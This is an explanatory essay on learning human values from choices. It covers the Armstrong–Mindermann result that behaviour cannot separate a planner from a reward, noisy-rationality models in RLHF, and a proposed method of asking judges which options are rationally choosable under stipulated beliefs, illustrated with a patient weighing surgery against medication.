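# Learning human values from judgements about rational choice under fixed beliefs

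## Why choices alone do not reveal values

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they choose. But a choice depends on what the chooser believes, what she values and how well she reasons from both, so someone who sees only the choice sees the combined result.

A patient with a chronic illness can choose between an operation that will either cure or kill her and a medication that will control the illness without curing it. She chooses the medication. Perhaps she values life with the illness almost as highly as life in full health. She may instead long to be rid of the illness but not trust the surgeon. Or she may trust the surgeon and find the illness hard to bear, but have reasoned badly because she could think only about dying during the operation.

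### Beliefs, values and decision rules

A belief, for present purposes, is a probability that the patient gives to an outcome, such as a 90% chance that the operation cures her. Her values are how good or bad she takes the outcomes to be, and a utility function puts them on a numerical scale. Set a cure at 1 and death at 0. Life with the managed illness then falls somewhere in between, at a number *m*. (Only the relative distances matter, so the choice of 0 and 1 is free.)

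The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the patient thinks the operation has a probability *p* of curing her, its expected utility is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is *p*. Suppose for simplicity that the medication is certain to work, so that its expected utility is *m*.

A decision rule is whatever procedure takes her from beliefs and values to a choice. The textbook rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, but people may follow others. With some invented numbers, the explanations of her refusal look like this:

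| Explanation | Probability of a cure (*p*) | Utility of life with the illness (*m*) | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doubts the surgeon | 0.5 | 0.7 | Highest expected utility |
| She values life with the illness highly | 0.9 | 0.95 | Highest expected utility |
| She reasons badly | 0.9 | 0.7 | Refuse anything that might kill her, however good the odds |

She chooses the medication in every row. An observer who assumes that she maximises expected utility learns only that *m* is at least as large as *p*, and a low *p* would always explain her choice as well as a high *m*. An observer who does not make this assumption learns even less. Her behaviour also does not show that the rule in the last row is bad reasoning, and some people would defend that rule.

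An agent's decision rule can produce patterns in its choices that are absent from its values. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017) describes an agent with three separate rankings of outcomes. The agent takes an action if two of the rankings favour it over every other action, and otherwise picks at random. Such an agent can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though none of its rankings is circular.

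### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Without further assumptions, watching the patient buy insurance, cross roads and choose dentists for thirty years would not tell us how she feels about risk. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even an observer with all the behavioural data there could ever be could not infer an agent's preferences without such assumptions.

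They start from the agent's policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation she could face. They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so watching her further would teach the observer nothing. They then treat the policy as the joint product of a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents her values. The planner, *p* (no longer a probability), takes a reward function and returns a policy. It includes everything that turns her values into actions, such as the patient's distrust of the surgeon and her decision rule. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π when *p*(*R*) = π.

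Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They then describe three ways to split any policy into a planner and a reward function. For the patient, these splits are as follows.

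- On the fully rational reading, the reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. She wanted to decline the operation, and she wanted every missed appointment and slip of the tongue just as much.
- On the anti-rational reading, both signs flip. Her reward function penalises exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. She unfailingly does what she least wants.
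- On the indifferent reading, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner gives out her policy whatever the reward. She declined because that is how she behaves, and no values come into it.

Each of these accounts predicts all of the patient's actions as accurately as a sensible friend's account would, although nobody would believe any of them about a real patient.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three odd pairs. For the fully rational reading, the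 code only has to return 1 if an action is the one the policy picks and 0 otherwise. The complexity of each odd pair therefore exceeds that of the simplest compatible pair by at most a small constant.

The friend's account, that the patient wants to live and reasons tolerably well, is about as simple as its opposite, that the patient wants to die and reasons exactly backwards. The opposite account puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The reversed planner does with −*R* what the original did with *R*, so the policy stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

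Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the friend's account is more complex than the odd pairs. They argue that a faithful account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts what she will pay for wine by less. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, since the mirror image alone stops simplicity from singling out the right values. Program length also depends on the programming language, so someone could rig a language to give the correct pair the shortest program. The result holds for languages in which operations like flipping a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call these languages "reasonable" but don't claim to have a full definition.

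Someone who wants to help the patient has to take the reward function out of the pair and act on it, and acting on *R* means doing the opposite of acting on −*R*. A critic can object that signs can also be flipped inside a physical theory so that the changes cancel, and physicists have not given up Occam's razor. But physicists can use either version of a theory if both make all the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the same distinction between modelling a person to predict her and modelling her to find out what she would want satisfied.

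Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper in this position does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half the worst possible shortfall. Caution does not solve this problem, because every reward function still fits the evidence. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function that fits, which is sensible once something has narrowed the candidates.

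Beliefs are also hard to recover from choices, even if the observer assumes the agent is rational. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that always makes the best choice according to its beliefs, and whose utilities the observer can see. In their example, the system has learned the true effects of two treatments and then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two internal models of the disease are consistent with everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite treatment choices for the new patients.

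### Normative assumptions

Still, people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that no amount of behavioural data could establish. They call these normative assumptions, and they concern which values an agent is likely to have or what counts as reasoning fairly well. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values outrank matters of taste. Many such assumptions are so obvious that programmers build them into a system without noticing, for instance when they correct what looks like an error in the data.

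A system that only imitates people can copy their behaviour without working out what they want. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they would do for themselves. To improve on the patient's decision, a system has to separate the parts of her behaviour that express what she wants from the parts that get in the way, and her behaviour alone does not determine which parts are which.

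Several proposals that seem to avoid the problem also rely on an assumption of this kind. One is to ask people how they want their lives to go. In the discussion below the essay, its author replies to a version of this proposal, objecting that it treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except their answer to that question. Another is to imagine an idealised version of the patient, which requires assuming which changes to her would be improvements.

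Looking inside the agent's head does not by itself reveal its values either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the argument, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. Even with its whole program in view, the switch might represent brain surgery that overrides what the machine wants, release from a duty that had held it back, or a change in what it enjoys. Readers objected that this machine has no more values than a retractable pen. This is a fair objection to the machine example, but a patient does have values, and even with a full account of her brain, someone would still need to say which of its processes were desires and which were errors.

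Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, are more hopeful about resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from making good use of limited time and mental effort. They suggest that building this idea into models of human choice may avoid the problem with relying on simplicity. This may work because resource rationality is a substantive claim about how people go wrong, which makes it a normative assumption itself, and a more plausible one than most.

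### Noisily rational choice

The most common assumption is that people choose well, with some random error. In the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *c*). Choice is random when β is zero, and the best option becomes nearly certain as β grows. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends on β times the difference between the two answers' rewards, and developers look for the rewards that best explain the comparisons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that direct preference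 optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, starts from the same kind of formula. Horter and colleagues object that holding β fixed, as developers usually do, treats every human error as noise of the same strength. They instead lower β for comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased, so their method relies on that model's judgement of what counts as a bias.

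The patient's case shows why systematic error matters. Suppose she gives the operation a 0.9 chance of success, values life with the illness at 0.7, and has a β of 5. The model then gives her a 27% chance of declining, so one refusal is unsurprising. But if a steady fear of surgery makes her decline ten times in a row, the probability of that under the model is about two in a million. A learner that assumes the model is correct and is given her beliefs will infer that she values life with the illness above 0.9, mistaking her fear for a value.

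The mistake would not show up as a poor fit between the model and the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability counts as noisily rational for some reward function, which need not be the agent's own. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even when people really are noisily rational, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on their situation.

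Beliefs affect the results in the same way. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a person who compares two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and someone who thinks it drives badly will prefer the detour, though both may want a quick journey without a crash. Standard preference models do not account for this belief. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues shifted participants' stated preferences by changing what participants believed about the agent's abilities.

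Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice holds a full house, and only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. These values are exact opposites, but calling is the right move under either, given the belief that goes with it. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that in practice one could find out which values she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although interpreting her behaviour this way already relies on many normative assumptions about people.

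The same idea suggests a way to study values in general. Researchers could describe an agent, such as the patient, and fix her beliefs by stipulating the probability she gives to each outcome. They could then ask people which choices would be rational for someone with those beliefs, and use the answers to narrow down what she could value.

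## How a judgement of rational choice becomes information about values

No single paper seems to have introduced this method, and it has no standard name. The most similar proposal is from Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the impossibility result. He suggests taking the missing assumptions from people's understanding of one another.

### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that Alice's behaviour outside her poker game with Bob helps reveal her motive only to someone who already assumes that she is an ordinary human being. On that assumption, if she loves Bob, she will respond when he flirts with her and confide in her closest friends. But the theorem also allows for an Alice whom nobody would recognise as human, because she cares only about money yet behaves in every situation exactly as a woman in love with Bob would.

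Because people share so many of their assumptions about each other, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract the assumptions people already use and build them into a system that learns values, instead of working out the right ones from first principles. According to a comment on his follow-up, *humans interpreting humans*, people may have evolved both to display their goals and to read other people's, which is a reason for optimism, but they may be reading social signals rather than the goals themselves.

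One commenter asked why learning how people infer values should be any easier than learning the values themselves. Armstrong replied that the rules people use to infer each other's values would work on anybody, while one person's values don't tell you another's. He added that these rules partly define what human values are. A critic objected that people misjudge each other's values because of bad information or muddled philosophy, and would correct some of these judgements if they thought for longer, so a system that acted on their first judgements would copy their mistakes. The critic also argued that the rules are just as hard to identify as the values. Armstrong agreed, but did not think the task was hopeless. He would look in people's minds for the moments when they model a situation and label some outcomes as better than others.

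Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, described a related approach in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020). He also models a person as a reward function and a planning module, and accepts that nobody can separate the two without extra assumptions. He proposes learning the planning module on tasks where the researcher already knows what the person wants, then reusing it on tasks where the researcher doesn't. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks.

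Another commenter on Armstrong's proposal asked what data anyone could use to learn how people make mistakes. The data would presumably be some part of human behaviour, and the theorem already assumes the observer has all of it. Armstrong's answer draws on *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* and its sequel, which describe algorithms that produce the same actions but that people would judge to have different preferences. If an algorithm's internal structure counts as evidence, the observer has evidence beyond behaviour.

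The commenter's question is also a problem for anyone who asks people which choices are rational, because the answers are behaviour too. Someone who says that the patient could rationally refuse the operation might be lying, or might mean something odd by "rationally". The theorem therefore still applies to this method. The method relies on the assumption that people mostly understand the question and mostly answer it sincerely, which is much easier to accept than a complete theory of how the patient herself goes wrong.

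Armstrong makes a similar concession in *Normative assumptions*. Training a system to spot lies and biases requires examples that somebody has labelled as such, which means asking people again. He thinks this is unavoidable because all training data consists of human answers of some sort, but he thinks some answers are more useful than others.

Armstrong uses anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number, to show why these judgements are useful. Almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. He finds it harder to classify the behaviour of people who offer more because the seller has complimented them, or less because the seller has insulted them. If the exchange will also be broadcast to the world, he considers that same behaviour perfectly rational. These are his own judgements and he ran no experiment, but many readers will share them. The behaviour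 has the same form each time, but the judgement changes with what people think a buyer could reasonably care about, so a judgement about rationality can carry information about values.

### What a verdict implies

The person who answers the question is the judge, and the person in the scenario is the described agent. The scenario stipulates the described agent's beliefs by giving P(*o* | *a*), the probability she assigns to outcome *o* if she takes option *a*. For any utility function *u*, the expected utility of the option is then

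EU(*a*, *u*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes.

The admissible values are the utility functions that the judge accepts as ones a rational agent could have. The researcher wants to learn the set of these functions, *U*. An option *a* is rationally choosable if at least one *u* in *U* gives it an expected utility at least as high as any alternative's.

When a judge says that an option is choosable, the researcher learns that at least one utility function in *U* ranks it first or tied for first, but cannot rule out any particular utility function. When a judge says that the option is not choosable, the researcher can rule out every utility function that ranks it first or tied for first. An option is not choosable if each admissible utility function ranks some alternative above it, and that alternative can differ from one function to another.

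A judge who accepted all utility functions would call every option choosable, since an agent who cared about nothing would be indifferent between the options. Agents with unusual preferences would have the same effect. For example, money pumps, sequences of trades that leave someone with circular preferences poorer each time round, are a standard way to show that such preferences are irrational, but a commenter on *Normative assumptions* points out that someone might just enjoy making the trades. A judge who says an option is not choosable must have excluded people like this, and a critic can say that the judge has already brought values into the answer.

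The wording of the question also matters, because asking what the patient *could rationally* choose doesn't require the judge to predict what she *would* choose. A judge who thinks most people dread surgery may predict that the patient will refuse an operation with a 99% chance of success, and also think that refusing would be a mistake.

Asking what she *must rationally* choose is a stricter version of the same question, because an agent must choose an option when no alternative is choosable. If there are only two options, a judge who says that she must have the operation implies that she could not rationally take the medication. With three or more options, the "could" question is more informative, because a judge who denies that she must have the operation implies that some other option is choosable but doesn't say which.

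### The patient's odds

The only unknown in the patient's case is *m*, the utility of life with the managed illness. As before, the medication has expected utility *m* and the operation has expected utility *p*, which is now her stipulated probability of a cure. She can rationally choose the operation if some admissible value of *m* is at most *p*, and the medication if some admissible value of *m* is at least *p*.

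Suppose that judges consider four versions of the patient, who differ only in *p*, and give these invented answers:

| Chance of a cure (*p*) | Options the judges accept | What follows for *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Medication only | Every admissible *m* is above 0.60 |
| 0.70 | Both | Some admissible *m* is at most 0.70, and some is at least 0.70 |
| 0.95 | Both | Some admissible *m* is at most 0.95, and some is at least 0.95 |
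| 0.99 | Operation only | Every admissible *m* is below 0.99 |

At 0.60, the judges say that she could not rationally have the operation. If any admissible *m* were 0.60 or lower, a patient with that value could rationally have it, so all of them must be higher. At 0.70, the judges say that she could rationally have it, so at least one admissible *m* is 0.70 or lower. The lowest admissible *m* is therefore above 0.60 and at most 0.70. By the same reasoning, the highest is at least 0.95 and below 0.99.

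The judges do not need to consider a patient with *p* = 0.80. They have already accepted some *m* of 0.70 or lower, which makes the operation choosable at 0.80, and some *m* of 0.95 or higher, which makes the medication choosable. Asking about this patient would only test whether the judges were consistent.

For the same reason, these questions cannot show whether the judges accept the values in the middle. A judge who accepts only 0.65 and 0.96 would give the same answers as one who accepts everything from 0.65 to 0.96. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a third option. Suppose the full operation has an 80% chance of success, and a milder operation has a 42.5% chance of curing the patient, a 50% chance of leaving her with the managed illness, and a 7.5% chance of killing her. The milder operation's expected utility is 0.425 + 0.5*m*. This is at least 0.80 when *m* is 0.75 or more,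 and at least *m* when *m* is 0.85 or less, so the milder operation is choosable only if some admissible *m* lies between 0.75 and 0.85.

A judge who accepted only 0.65 and 0.96 would reject the milder operation, because a patient at 0.65 does better with the full operation (0.80 against 0.75) and a patient at 0.96 does better with the medication (0.96 against 0.905). Neither alternative is better than the milder operation for both patients. Such gaps between admissible values may be unlikely when only a single number is in question, but researchers who study several outcomes at once would need menus like this one to learn the shape of the set of admissible values.

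### Choosing the next question

The researcher can narrow down each end of the range by bisection, asking each time about the midpoint of the remaining interval. The lowest admissible *m* lies between 0.60 and 0.70, so the next scenario for that end should set *p* at 0.65. If the judges allow the operation, the lowest value is at most 0.65; otherwise it is higher. For the highest value, the next scenario should set *p* at 0.97. Each question halves the interval, so seven questions are enough to narrow the whole scale to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

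Plain bisection is fragile, however. If a judge misreads one scenario, the procedure discards the half that contains the right answer and never goes back to it. A safer version keeps track of probabilities:

1. Start with a probability distribution for where the lowest admissible *m* lies, and another for the highest.
2. Pick one end, and set *p* at the point that splits its distribution into two equally probable halves.
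3. Describe a patient who gives the operation that chance of success. To learn about the lowest value, ask a judge whether she could rationally have the operation. To learn about the highest, ask whether she could rationally take the medication.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule, using an assumed rate of error among the judges.
5. Continue until both distributions are narrow enough, and report the range along with the remaining uncertainty about its ends.

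Suppose that judges give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and that the lowest value is equally likely to lie above or below 0.65. One judge allows the operation at 0.65. This answer is nine times as likely if the lowest value is 0.65 or less, so the odds of that become 9 to 1. If a second judge disagrees, the odds return to even, and if a third agrees with the first, they go back to 9 to 1. Judges presumably make more mistakes near the boundary, so a better model would let the error rate fall with distance from it.

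Under this kind of error model, judges are usually right and make mistakes at random, much like the patient in the noisily rational model. It has the same weakness, which is that mistakes can be systematic. If most judges dread surgery, they will tend to err in the same direction, and asking more of them will increase the researcher's confidence but not the accuracy of the estimate.

The researcher also has to decide how to combine the judgements of judges who really disagree. If one judge accepts values from 0.62 to 0.96 and another accepts values from 0.70 to 0.90, a permissive researcher can keep every value that either accepts, and a strict one can keep only the values that both accept. Majority voting is a natural compromise and works well when the choice is between two options. The lowest value it keeps is the median of the judges' lowest values, and the highest is the median of their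 highest.

With three options, a majority vote can reject all of them. Suppose the options are the full operation at 80%, the milder operation and the medication, and each of three judges accepts a single value of *m*. The judge who accepts 0.70 allows only the full operation, the judge who accepts 0.80 allows only the milder one, and the judge who accepts 0.90 allows only the medication. Each option therefore loses by two votes to one, so the majority view is that the patient cannot rationally choose any of them. Only an empty set of admissible values could produce that result. It is safer to estimate each judge's set first and then combine the sets.

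Researchers who infer values from people's own choices can also report how uncertain they are. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) presents a model that does this for choices in economic games, with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often it is right. When the target is one person's values, more data can bring the estimate close to a single point. More answers from judges will locate the two ends of the range more precisely, but the range will stay wide if the judges think that reasonable people can differ about life with an illness.

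### The standard gamble, and whose values these are

Health economists have long used a question with almost the same structure, called the standard gamble. They ask someone to imagine living with an illness for the rest of her life and being offered a treatment that restores her to full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once. They vary *p* until she finds taking the treatment and living with the illness equally good. If she maximises expected utility, the value of *p* at that point is her *m*, so if she is indifferent at 0.80, she values life with the illness at 0.80.

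The standard gamble measures one number, the respondent's own point of indifference, while the judges' answers have two boundaries. They think nobody could rationally have the operation below the lower boundary or refuse it above the upper one. Between the two, they leave the choice to the patient.

The standard gamble also takes the respondent's way of deciding at face value. A patient who refuses anything that might kill her will turn down the treatment at every *p* below 1, so the standard gamble puts her *m* at 1, as if the illness cost her nothing. Most people would find this implausible if she also complained about her symptoms every day. The judges in the example reject her refusal at 0.99, so a researcher who trusts them would not read it as a sign of what she values. (Whether people's answers to standard gambles predict their treatment choices is a further question.)

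However, the judges' answers are not about this patient in particular. They limit what the judges would accept in anyone who faced the choice. To estimate her own *m*, a researcher has to combine those limits with information about her. Suppose that she gives the operation a 90% chance of success and refuses it. If she is rational, her *m* is at least 0.90, and if the judges are right, it is below 0.99. Her own choice and the assumption that she made it rationally narrow the range much more than the judges' answers do.

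That assumption can be wrong without the judges' answers showing it. In one explanation of the patient's refusal, she gave the operation a 90% chance of success and valued life with the illness at 0.7, but refused because she could think only about dying. The judges allow either option at 0.90, so the researcher would infer that her *m* was at least 0.90. The judges' answers would expose the mistake only if she also refused at 0.99. Even then, her stated belief might not have been her real one, or the judges might have been too strict.

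The judges can also help to exclude the reversed account of the patient, in which she wants to die and reasons exactly backwards. Setting a cure at 1 and death at 0 already assumes that she prefers the cure. A researcher who doesn't want to assume this can first ask the judges whether a patient like her could rationally choose certain death over a certain cure. If they say no, the researcher can take the assumption from their answer.

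The limits also depend on who the judges are. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong argues that people's ability to read motives comes from human evolution, not from pure logic. It can go badly wrong with non-human minds, and sometimes goes wrong with human ones. He expects that humans and aliens would each read the other's motives in ways the other thought incorrect, however much information they had. A panel of alien judges might accept quite different values for the same patient.

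Judges may also not have thought about the question before. Armstrong observes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that a person has few of her preferences in mind at any one time, although a question can immediately bring others to mind. A judge who has never considered what odds would make surgery the only rational choice may therefore still have a ready answer. But some judges will decide on the spot, and their answers may then depend on how the researcher describes the patient.

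### Outcomes that nobody asked about

The judges' answers concern only three outcomes. We can use expected utility to extend them to any gamble over those outcomes, such as the milder operation, but not to a new outcome, such as the patient losing her voice. Anyone who tries to learn values from behaviour faces the same difficulty, because people care about far more than they will ever have a chance to show. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025).

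One response is to look for statistical patterns. Spotify can predict that someone will like a band she has never heard from data about millions of other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for values in general. Many situations are too personal for other people's preferences to be a good guide, and some outcomes, such as an unprecedented catastrophe, have no past cases to learn from.

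He thinks that people solve the problem differently. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin and has no record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is confident that the cousin would not want one in his bedroom tonight. He infers this by assuming that the cousin values his health, which a scorpion would threaten. On this view, people hold many of their values because of more basic values and beliefs about what leads to what, so an observer who knows these can work out the rest.

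His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*),

where *r*(*o*) is how much she values *o* for its own sake, and the sum runs over the outcomes *x* that *o* affects. The impact of *o* on *x* is the expected value of *x* happening or not happening if *o* occurs, minus the same expected value if *o* does not occur. With invented numbers, suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, that not having it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 8%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 2 to 0.8, so being vaccinated is worth 1.2 to her, even if she does not value it at all for its own sake. If she were already immune, the vaccine would make no difference and would be worth nothing.

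De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers have overlooked this structure because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A system that watches her get the vaccine may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and then fail to infer that she would also like to avoid the flu in other ways. The patient's *m* has the same limitation, because it is one number for everything about life with the illness, including the pain, the lost work and the time she still gets with her family. If a new drug removed the pain, we could not tell from *m* alone how much better off the patient was.

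This kind of inference depends on what the agent thinks leads to what, which the stipulated beliefs specify. Suppose that a fitness course would raise the patient's chance of surviving the operation from 0.90 to 0.94, and that she has no other reason to take it. If her *m* is 0.90 or lower, she will have the operation either way, and the course is worth 0.04 to her. If her *m* is 0.94 or higher, she will take the medication either way, and the course is worth nothing. In between, it is worth 0.94 − *m*. The judges in the example accept some values of *m* below 0.90 and some above 0.94, so they are committed to the course being possibly worth 0.04 to one rational patient and nothing to another, although nobody has asked them about it. Their answers in the table do not show whether they accept any *m* between 0.90 and 0.94, and therefore whether the course could also be worth an amount between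 these.

The judges' answers are sometimes enough to determine what a course is worth. A course that raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.55 would be worth nothing to any patient the judges accept, because every admissible *m* is above 0.60 and these patients would take the medication with or without the course.

Reasoning in the opposite direction is much weaker. De Font-Reaulx suggests that someone who sees Miriam get the vaccine can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. But she may have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother, or because her employer insisted. In the formula, an observer who knew that V(*o*) was 1.2 would still not know how much came from *r*(*o*) and how much from each impact. Choices underdetermine values, and derived values underdetermine basic ones in the same way. De Font-Reaulx would deal with this by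 using prior information about what people tend to want, which brings back the assumptions that Armstrong hopes to extract.

The formula can also count the same loss twice. This happens if Miriam minds the flu only because it makes her miss work, but the sum includes both the flu and the missed work. Whoever uses the formula has to decide which outcomes she cares about for their own sake and which only for their effects, and the judges' answers about whole options do not determine this.

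Inferring a new value from basic ones also requires a reasonably complete list of the basic ones. For example, if Macron's cousin studies scorpions for a living, he may be delighted to find one in his bedroom. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience to support his view. It may well show that brains compute expected values, but it does not show that the list of basic values is short or that one person could write down another's. He offers no experiment of his own on how well people or machines make these inferences.

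His argument is most convincing for large catastrophes. A catastrophe damages almost everything that people care about, so an observer can predict that they would want to avoid it without knowing how they weigh one thing against another. For many other new outcomes, the observer needs to know those weights. If a treatment would cure a patient but take away her voice, an observer who knows only that she values both her health and her singing can't tell whether she would want it. A researcher would have to ask the judges about this new scenario, and they might well say that she could rationally accept or refuse the treatment.

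De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when someone's values rest on a false belief. A man may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and it is unclear whether an AI system should help him smoke. A researcher who can stipulate beliefs can ask about two smokers with the same basic values, one who thinks smoking is harmless and one who knows the risks. Judges may well say that only the first could rationally keep smoking. Their answers would show how much the value of smoking depends on the belief, but the system would still need another principle to decide which smoker to act for.

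## What "rationally" must mean for the answers to be informative

A judge who says that the patient could not rationally refuse an operation with a 99% chance of success thinks that something would be wrong with a patient who refused it. The patient might have failed to act on her own values, or she might have acted on values that the judge thinks nobody has good reason to hold. The researcher can learn about *m*, the utility of life with the illness, only if judges are willing to criticise a patient's values.

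### Coherent desires and sensible desires

An agent is structurally rational if their beliefs, desires and choices are coherent, whatever the desires are. An agent is substantively rational if there is good reason to have the beliefs and desires they have. A patient who refuses surgery because she enjoys her symptoms may be structurally rational, but many people would doubt that she is substantively rational.

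John Broome, in *Practical reason*, uses "rationality" for coherence and "normativity" for what a person ought to do or has reason to do. Broome (2023), in *John Broome*, an annotated list of his publications, gives a quick argument for the distinction, which is that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, while what she has reason to do also depends on other things. For example, two patients could have exactly the same beliefs and desires, but one of them has an incompetent surgeon and doesn't know it. They are equally rational in Broome's sense, although the patient with the incompetent surgeon has a strong reason not to have the operation.

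If the judges use "rationally" in Broome's sense and put no limits on what the patient may want, every *m* from 0 to 1 is admissible. Whatever the operation's chance of success, a patient with an *m* of 0 can coherently have it, and a patient with an *m* of 1 can coherently refuse it. The judges will therefore always answer "both", and the researcher will learn nothing about *m*.

Even these permissive judges should reject some options. Imagine a treatment with a 30% chance of a cure, a 50% chance of leaving the patient with the managed illness and a 20% chance of killing her. The alternatives are the medication and an operation with an 80% chance of success. The treatment's expected utility is 0.30 + 0.5*m*. The operation beats it when *m* is below 1, and the medication beats it when *m* is above 0.60, so no value of *m* makes it the best choice. A judge can reject it from the arithmetic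 alone, so the researcher learns nothing from the rejection about how bad the illness is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same weakness in attempts to predict an AI system's behaviour from the assumption that it is coherent. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, so a theorist usually can't predict much without restricting which utility functions the agent might have. They describe expected utility theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, meaning that it covers how an agent should satisfy her preferences but not where those preferences should come from.

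If the judges instead mean substantive rationality, their answers do narrow down *m*. But a judge who rejects a refusal at 0.99 has already decided that life with this illness could not reasonably be valued at 99% of the way from death to full health. The circularity objection is that the researcher wanted to learn about values, but the judge had to apply a view about values to answer the question.

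### Hume's finger and Parfit's Tuesdays

David Hume thought that reason could not criticise desires at all. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes his claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Hume allows that a desire can rest on a false judgement, but then the judgement is unreasonable, not the desire. So once a researcher has stipulated the patient's beliefs, a judge who follows Hume has no grounds for calling any of the patient's desires irrational.

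Many of Hume's followers accept some limits. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who say only that no single preference can be irrational, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. A moderate Humean would criticise someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, or a patient who accepts the operation at odds of 0.70 but refuses it at 0.90 when nothing else has changed. But she would still accept every value of *m*, so her answers to single questions would be as uninformative as the extreme Humean's.

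Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a famous example against Hume. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knows that he will be the one in pain and that the days of the week are a convention. Parfit concludes that the man's preference is irrational because it depends on an arbitrary distinction between days.

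This is hard to deny, but it does not help much with the patient. A judge who agrees with Parfit can rule out utility functions on which the same pain matters less on one day than on another, but neither an *m* of 0.30 nor an *m* of 0.995 is arbitrary in that way. To narrow the range to between 0.60 and 0.99, the judge needs opinions about how bad this illness is, and narrowing it further requires stronger opinions.

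People also disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a dispute over whether it is rational to care less about a benefit merely because it is further off. John Rawls thought this irrational, because now and later are equally parts of one life. Others reply that a person is a series of overlapping selves, and that caring less about a distant future self may be as rational as caring less about a stranger. Judges on opposite sides would disagree about whether a patient is rational to avoid surgery this month if that means a worse operation in ten years.

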